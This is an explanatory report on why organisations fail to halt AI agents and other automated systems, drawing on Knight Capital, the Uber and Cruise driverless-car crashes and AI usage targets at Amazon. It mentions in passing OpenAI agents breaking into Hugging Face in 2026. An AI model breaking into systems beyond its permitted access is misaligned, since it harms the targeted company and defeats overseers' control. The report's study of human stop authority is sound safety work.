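# Organisational failures in AI agent deployment: incentives, incident reviews and the power to stop a system

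## What it takes for an organisation to stop an AI agent

An organisational failure in AI agent deployment happens when people could have stopped an AI system from doing harm, or stopped it sooner, but the way their organisation worked hindered them. The warning may have gone to someone who did not read it, or to someone who read it but lacked the power to act, or who had that power but also had good personal reasons not to use it. Cases range from driverless test cars to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers had already studied the same problem for decades in reactors, spacecraft, hospitals and software companies, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

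An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or driving a car, over many steps with little human direction. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent products and required each to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into steps, change its surroundings directly instead of only talking, and be able to adapt to new tasks. The last requirement would exclude a driverless car, which does only one task. The broader definition suits this subject better because an agent's versatility has little to do with whether a company can stop it.

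Outsiders can learn little about how companies control their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. Much of what anyone knows about stopping automated systems therefore comes from cases where someone failed to stop one.

### Means, authority and willingness

An organisation needs three things to stop an AI agent, which people often confuse: a technical means, stop authority and willingness. The technical means might be a command that ends the process, a brake pedal, or a way to cancel the agent's passwords. Stop authority is a named person's recognised right to halt a system without first getting permission. An organisation can establish it in its decision rights, a written statement of who may pause, end or restart an activity. The person with that authority must also be willing to use it, even at three in the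 morning with half the facts. Buying a product with an off switch provides only the means, and a well-drafted policy can establish authority while leaving everyone afraid to exercise it.

Many organisations seem unsure how quickly they could stop an AI system, or whether they have a process for doing so. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, 56% of respondents did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). In a preview of the same poll, 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour (ISACA, 2026). Much of that belief seems untested, since *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't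 have* (Norton, 2026) reports that only 12% said their organisation regularly tests its shutdown or override procedures.

These figures measure what respondents know rather than what their employers can do, and someone else in the organisation may have the answer. But one would expect auditors and security staff to have it, and a procedure they have never heard of is of little use in an emergency. According to a commentary ISACA published on the results, a policy is not enough, and an organisation should be able to say quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

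### The six steps of a stop

People must complete six steps between the first sign of trouble and a safe return to normal. Each step can fail for reasons unrelated to the technology.

1. Notice a signal. This fails when alerts go to a shared mailbox that belongs to nobody, or arrive in such numbers that staff stop opening them.
2. Recognise what it means. The employee watching the screen may never have learned what the system looks like when it is healthy, while the engineer who would know at a glance works in another department.
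3. Report it. A junior employee who suspects a problem has to risk looking foolish, or risk annoying a manager with a deadline.
4. Decide. If nobody has stop authority, the question travels upwards until it reaches someone who feels entitled to answer it. The agent keeps running in the meantime.
5. Carry out the halt. The person who made the decision may not have the access needed to execute it, or may discover that nobody has tried the procedure since the system last changed.
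6. Decide when to restart. Every hour of downtime costs money, so managers can be tempted to restart once the symptoms have gone and before anyone has found the cause.

In a small incident, the on-call responder, the employee on duty who receives alerts and first decides how to handle them, may do all of this alone in a few minutes. Stop authority matters most for the third and fourth steps. A responder who may halt the system without asking does not first have to find a manager, explain an alert they only half understand and persuade the manager to act.

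### Four ideas from other industries

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary report on the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". In plain terms, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety takes time or money. Much of the 1991 report is practical advice, such as leaving no gaps or overlaps in responsibilities, not basing rewards on output alone, and not punishing errors in ways that teach staff to hide them. The group also predicted that operators would insist they already did this.

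Chernobyl shows why the group looked beyond the control room. The Soviet account, on which the 1986 report relied, blamed the operators almost entirely. When the advisory group revisited the accident in 1992, the IAEA shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the institutions around it, though it still called critical actions by the operators ill judged. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, but nobody corrected it or made sure that other plants understood it. In terms of the six steps, people noticed the signal three years before the accident, but the response failed somewhere between recognition and decision.

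Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets and advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them and launched at 36°F. Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but she learned from the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently. Engineers had found problems with the seals after earlier flights and fixed them each time. As the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the seals as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*,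 Vaughan therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

If staff are following the rules and the rules have come to tolerate the warning, an audit that looks for rule-breakers will find nothing wrong. A summary of the book by AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government patient-safety service, identifies two causes besides schedule pressure: knowledge stayed inside separate groups, and staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and the investigation board, on which Vaughan sat, reached similar findings to those on *Challenger*.

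*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". It bears more on whether people report a problem than on the later steps in stopping a system. In Edmondson's earlier hospital research, a nurse on one team said that mistakes with such toxic drugs were serious, so nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager. A nurse elsewhere in the same hospital said of mistakes, "You get put on trial!" The second nurse's manager would hear less about mistakes, though the drugs were just as dangerous. Edmondson did not mean niceness or low standards, and she distinguished psychological safety from team cohesion, which can make people less willing to disagree. Her 1999 study of 51 teams in one manufacturing company found that psychological safety was correlated with asking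 for help, discussing errors and similar behaviour, but none of the teams was deciding whether to shut down a dangerous system.

A postmortem is a written review of an incident that sets out what happened, why, and what will change. A blameless postmortem looks for causes in the system and does not punish people for honest mistakes. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large software services, tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide problems. The software engineer John Allspaw made the same case for the online marketplace Etsy in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers there could describe in detail, without fear of retribution, what they did, saw and assumed. In return, the company expected them to help prevent a repeat,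 so he considered them very much "on the hook".

Google's chapter also describes an engineer who released a change that took down a critical service. He reversed it at once, which limited the outage to four minutes. Colleagues gave him two bonuses, and an audience of thousands, including the founders, applauded him. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but the chapter gives no figures. Experiments on debriefs and stop cords are a better source for measured effects.

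### An illustration: when the responder should halt and does not

Blame can defeat a stop even when every employee is competent and honest. The following numbers are invented, as an illustration.

An on-call responder sees an AI agent behaving oddly. Halting it will cost the company $200,000 in lost work. If the agent carries on, there is a 2% chance that it does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. That is five times the cost of the halt, so the company should want the agent stopped.

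The calculation is different for a responder who cares only about avoiding blame. Suppose a needless halt always brings one unit of blame. (A halt that prevents a disaster will usually look needless too, because no disaster occurs.) Suppose also that if the responder lets the agent run and the harm occurs, the responder is blamed in only one case in ten, because responsibility is diffuse and others saw the alert as well, but that this blame is 100 units. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected blame for letting the agent run is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2 units, against 1 unit for halting it, so the responder leaves it running.

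Several changes reverse the choice:

| Change to one number | Expected blame for carrying on | Expected blame for halting | Better choice for the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | Carry on |
| Chance of harm is 12%, not 2% | 1.2 | 1 | Halt |
| Blame for harm arrives in 60% of cases, not 10% | 1.2 | 1 | Halt |
| Blame for harm is 600 times worse, not 100 | 1.2 | 1 | Halt |
| Blame for a halt arrives in 10% of cases, not 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Halt |

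The company gains from a halt whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%, since 0.4% of a $50 million loss equals the $200,000 cost of halting. The responder gains only when the chance exceeds 10%. At any chance between those figures, including 2%, a sensible employee does the wrong thing for the company by letting the agent run. Normalisation of deviance makes this worse, because each night without harm lowers the responder's estimate of the danger.

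Managers might try to close the gap by punishing people harder for disasters. This works in theory, as the third and fourth rows of the table show, but employees who fear a ruinous penalty can protect themselves more easily by never admitting they saw the alert than by halting the agent. That lowers the chance of blame and deprives the company of the information it needs for the next incident. Reducing the blame for needless halts avoids this side effect, but removing it entirely goes too far. A responder who faces no blame for halting may stop the agent over a risk of one in a thousand, where the expected harm is $50,000 and the halt costs $200,000. With these numbers, the two thresholds coincide when the expected blame for a halt is 0.04 units, so the best amount of blame is slightly above zero and far below one.

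Real people also have consciences, and some will halt a system whatever the consequences for themselves. But the assumption that a cautious halt attracts blame is plausible. In July 2015 the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its systems and suspended trading for hours. Allspaw (2019) recalled that he and three colleagues sent the *New York Times* an article praising the exchange for accepting a loss of profit and reputation to avoid doing harm. The newspaper declined it and ran a piece entitled "The Bumbling and Irrelevant New York Stock Exchange", which treated the halt as an overreaction to an ordinary glitch. Within the exchange, however, the president took responsibility for the decision, praised the technical staff and blamed nobody, according to the rejected article.

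### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Three years earlier, another financial firm, Knight Capital, had kept its system running. Knight was a US broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was conventional software, not an AI agent, but it acted faster than people could follow, and the firm had given staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The fullest official account is the settlement order of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

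According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one of eight servers while installing code for a new trading programme at Knight. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later software change had disconnected Power Peg from the counter that stopped it once an order was complete. When the new orders reached the server, Power Peg kept sending trades for each one even after it had been completed.

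From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in an account that the firm used for trades it could not match to an order. They had more trouble recognising what this meant. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, so staff had to know the figure. The screen also raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these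 came from. Reporting seems to have been Knight's smallest difficulty, since senior staff were looking at the problem from the first minutes.

Knight had no procedure for deciding what to do about the fault, and left its technology team to find it while the router went on trading. In the SEC's view, a firm with Knight's access to the market should have told its technicians plainly when to disconnect a faulty system. Without such a rule, people naturally try to repair the system, because that feels like a response and nobody has to take responsibility for pulling the firm out of the market. But the firm is then choosing to keep trading until the repair is finished.

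While trying to repair the fault, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Further incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself behaved abnormally. The firm knew how to build an automatic cut-off, because it had one that stopped certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it had not built one for the router.

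In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

The SEC's order does not explain how Knight decided to resume, which is the sixth step, but an earlier incident suggests how the firm approached such decisions. In October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery test. The desk quoted prices from that data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm adjusted that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders to the market.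 The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted to such events "narrowly", making changes that would prevent only the exact problem from recurring.

The law already addressed much of this. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to maintain controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond pre-set financial limits. Brokers must document the controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight assessed its own compliance in 2011 and concluded that it met the requirements. The assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error that he did not notice. Knight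 paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule, as the SEC set it out, did not require firms to name a person with authority to disconnect. The SEC derived the need for guidance on disconnecting from a general duty to have procedures "reasonably designed" to manage risk. A firm could therefore read the rule carefully, build every filter it listed, and still have no plan for the fourth step of a stop.

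Allspaw objected to treating the SEC's order as an explanation. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), he argued that a regulator compares conduct with rules, whereas a postmortem has to explain why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Sentences about what staff failed to do describe events that never happened. He also asked whether readers would judge Knight's precautions so harshly had it lost $1,000. The SEC's findings about missing controls hold whatever anyone was thinking, but his objection limits what those findings can explain. The order does not record whether anybody at Knight proposed disconnecting during those 45 minutes, whom they would have had to ask, or what they expected to happen to them if they were wrong.

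## Driverless test cars at Uber and Cruise

Unlike Knight Capital, which had given nobody the job of disconnecting its router, companies that put driverless cars on public roads employed people to step in when the software failed, either from the driver's seat or from a remote centre. Two crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, are among the earliest well-investigated cases in which an AI system seriously harmed someone in public despite such staff.

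### Uber in Tempe: what the car detected

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. She could take over at any moment, without anyone's permission, by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. Uber had therefore given her both a technical means and stop authority.

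The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the result of a 20-month investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

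| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
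| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators for that situation, and they told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians on the job.

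### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but, by design, took no evasive action for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber was worried about false alarms, because braking hard for no reason is itself dangerous.

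If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the collision less severe. Uber's design relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but in Tempe her first alert was this alarm, which sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to respond.

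The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its brakes switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash, so Uber could probably have kept this protection if it had given the work priority earlier.

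### One operator instead of two

When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October of that year, Uber gave both jobs to one person per car. It had installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and it told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people.

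The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put low on the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

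A rough calculation shows how much the second person could help. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). In practice, colleagues influence each other. Someone in the passenger seat would probably have objected to the television show, but two people can also each assume that the other is watching.

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. According to the research the agency reviewed, people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. An employer that relies on a person to watch such a machine therefore has to compensate for this predictable weakness.

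Uber banned its test-car operators from using phones at the wheel, told them to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel, and recorded them with cameras in the cars. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine. Managers therefore knew before the Tempe crash that some operators used their phones, and could have checked how common it was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in that crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

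The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed, and the agency traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also filled the safety manager's role, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

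Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent. Testing was going well, so they decided they could do without the second person. This resembles normalisation of deviance, except that NASA's trouble-free flights followed known warning signs, while at Uber the uneventful trips seemed to justify removing a safeguard.

### The warning e-mail

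On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations at Uber's self-driving unit, e-mailed an 890-word warning to the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and to other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information published the e-mail that December, and all later coverage relies on that one report. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, noted that the site had verified the claims with current and former employees.

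Miller wrote that "the cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (quoted in Sherman, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, 2018) and that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He warned that some operators lacked proper training and that the company kept others on "even if they repeatedly screwed up" (quoted in Highways Magazine, *Uber exec “warned of safety dangers before fatal crash*, 2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each car (reported in Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

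Miller's accident figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, but the NTSB found only 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records from September 2016 to March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these. The NTSB counted only cars in self-driving mode, so Miller may have included damage that happened while people were driving. The NTSB's findings support his criticism of the operators and his proposal for a second person, neither of which depends on the count.

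According to Futurism's *Warning Signs*, the recipients appeared to have ignored the e-mail. That may be unfair, since five days is a short time to reorganise a test programme, but they could have paused testing at once while they looked into his claims, and they did not. Miller had completed the first three steps in stopping a system: he noticed a problem, recognised what it meant and reported it to the right people. The fourth step depended on executives who had recently removed the safeguard he wanted back. He left Uber the same month, and the coverage does not establish why.

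### What Uber changed, and who faced charges

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in December 2018. In late 2019 it still limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

Uber's changes went well beyond the fault that killed Herzberg. The company put two people in each car again, as Miller had proposed, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency brakes on and removed the one-second delay. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than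 four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also set up a safety department separate from the development teams.

Any employee could now report a concern and request a suspension of testing. This would have given Miller a recognised route for his warning, but not the power to stop testing, because someone else still had to grant the request.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB does not determine legal liability, so its findings about Uber do not conflict with this outcome. But because the managers who removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched were not charged,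 an employee at another company might reasonably conclude that the person at the controls will take the blame.

### Cruise in San Francisco: the collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), ran a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after such impacts, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

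Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators afterwards. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview any regulators or examine whether the cars were safe.

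Cruise had staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around a car after an accident. One of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, according to a colleague's notes. Cruise told regulators that these staff gave the car no input until its final stop. At 7 mph, roughly the speed regulators later cited, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so nobody in Arizona could realistically have intervened, though people could still decide whether to stop the rest of the fleet.

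### What Cruise's employees knew

The first video available to staff lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but followed an instruction to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel. He believed the instruction was meant to protect the pedestrian's privacy. A longer video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until all the car's other data had uploaded, more than four hours later.

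At 3:45 a.m., Matthew Wood, a senior engineer, used technical data from the remote centre to conclude that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it, and posted this in a channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where his conclusion was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, told six other senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Cruise therefore knew the central fact before its first meeting with officials that day.

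Senior leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. "We are under siege," one executive wrote shortly before midnight. At 6:45 a.m. the leaders discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided against it. Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

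Shortly after noon, engineers and safety staff showed senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should stop operating its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare combination of events.

That view had some merit, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles and none had injured a pedestrian before. But all the cars had the same fault, so any of them might drag someone in a similar collision. Cruise eventually recalled 950 of its driving systems to correct it. Vogt and West could have grounded the fleet for a few days to find out how quickly engineers could fix the problem, and Cruise could surely have afforded to do so. They also had strong reasons to play down the accident. The director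 of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the permits for driverless cars, was visiting Cruise that day for a meeting originally arranged to discuss expanding its fleet.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's team discussed the dragging before its call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to an employee's notes, a senior lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case officials asked about the dragging, but did not plan to bring it up. Several employees described this approach as letting the video speak for itself.

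Wood tried to play the full 45-second video from his home computer, but his internet connection kept failing. Two people present recalled that on one attempt he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and did not resume it. The officials did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video about two and a half hours later.

The 11:30 a.m. DMV meeting went much the same way. DMV officials later said that the video they saw ended with the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise participants believed they had played the full version, but an examination of Wood's computer did not establish whether they had. Some of Cruise's representatives did not know about the dragging themselves. Its chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, said he was unaware of it when he went into the meeting and when he left.

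The connection worked in mid-afternoon, when Wood showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed that the car had moved again and asked whether the woman was underneath it. Cruise's staff said yes. A clear video could therefore convey the fact, which gives the approach some support, but the meeting also shows how much Cruise had left to chance that morning. Two of Cruise's four representatives had never seen the full video before, and one of them was shocked to see the car move.

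Cruise could have corrected the omission in its written reports to NHTSA, which requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the company's lawyers approved it without discussing whether to mention the dragging. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It included the dragging only in the third report, in November, after GM had pressed it to do so. Cruise did not give the DMV the full video until 13 October.

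### Explanations and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. More than 200 people had passed through the online "war room", yet no one was responsible for making sure regulators learned all the important facts. Leaders disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the collision. The firm recommended a much smaller team with one person clearly in charge.

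The lawyers did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators. They thought it implausible that the company would hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA on the same day. However, two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers reasoned that this relief did not prove an earlier plan to deceive. That is true, but people who felt relieved had realised that the DMV might not know, and they still did not call the regulator back.

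The Quinn report also warrants some caution because a law firm wrote it for its own clients, Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. GM's role matters because it owned about 79% of Cruise and its staff later pushed for the fuller report to NHTSA.

Cruise's explanation changed. On 24 October Vogt told the DMV's director that the company had focused on correcting the claim that its car had caused the accident, and accepted that it should have drawn attention to the second movement. When Cruise released the report in January 2024, it described the first impact as unavoidable and attributed the dragging to a classification error by the software. It also admitted that it "fell woefully short" and accepted the lawyers' conclusions (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully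 short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). GM blamed poor leadership (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*).

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise paused driverless operations in its other cities within days. Vogt resigned in November. By late January, 11 employees connected with the briefings had left, and Cruise had announced it would cut 24% of its workforce. The company offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

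Liedtke (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department was also investigating. In a deferred prosecution agreement that November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions. The admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' more charitable account ten months earlier. The three payments totalled about $2.1 million, almost certainly far less than the loss of the San Francisco business cost Cruise.

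### The two cases compared

Uber lost its chance to prevent the crash at the first of the six steps, because the person responsible for noticing danger was not watching. That was her fault, but Uber had made it more likely. It had removed the second employee from the car, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, rarely reviewed the camera recordings, and built software that delayed its alarm until the last fifth of a second before impact. She had full authority to stop the car, but Uber's decisions made it unlikely that she would do so in time.

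Cruise's employees recognised the problem and reported it to the top of the company within about nine hours. Vogt and West then decided to keep the fleet running. The DMV could also stop the cars, but Cruise did not tell it about an important reason to do so. The fleet stayed on San Francisco's streets for three weeks. Cruise was responsible for only part of that delay, because the DMV took another 11 days to act after it had the full video.

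Growth mattered at both companies. Uber moved to one operator per car partly to run more cars, and Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco when it chose not to ground its fleet. Both also treated a good record as a reason to accept less protection.

Both programmes have ended. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into its driver-assistance programme.

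## Usage targets and outages at Amazon and Meta

Just as Uber and Cruise wanted more driverless cars on the road, Amazon and Meta wanted more AI agents working internally, and encouraged staff to use them heavily. Both companies then had incidents in which employees let an agent act, or acted on its advice, without enough checking. No public evidence shows that the push for usage caused any of these incidents, but such a push affects how much time and reason employees have to check what an agent does.

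### How a company pushes staff to use agents

A company can set a target for the share of staff who use an AI tool each week and track progress on a dashboard. It can rank employees by how much they use AI, or ask about AI use when deciding ratings and promotions.

These methods differ from ordinary pressure to release or finish work by a date, such as the release deadlines at OpenAI. A deadline rewards finished work whether or not the employee used an agent, but a usage target rewards running the agent. An engineer who halts a misbehaving agent and finishes the job by hand therefore scores worse on a usage target, even if halting it was right.

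Companies have a reasonable argument for pushing employees to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argued that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive. But he thought rewarding sheer usage was unhealthy because "you get the behavior that you create the incentive for", according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

### What Amazon and Meta set

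Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company also reportedly steered engineers away from outside tools such as Claude Code, which some of them preferred, according to Gizmodo. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to want its own engineers to use it.

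Parts of Amazon made AI use a factor in promotions and performance reviews. Lazarus (2025) reported in *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion* that Amazon's smart-home business began requiring staff who wanted a promotion to show that they had used AI, in the same month that Kiro launched. Amazon also used an internal system called Clarity to record how often employees used AI tools, according to Perloff in *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*. Managers could see which tools an employee used, and one supply-chain team's performance reviews included a question about how staff had used AI to innovate (The Asia Business Daily, *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*).

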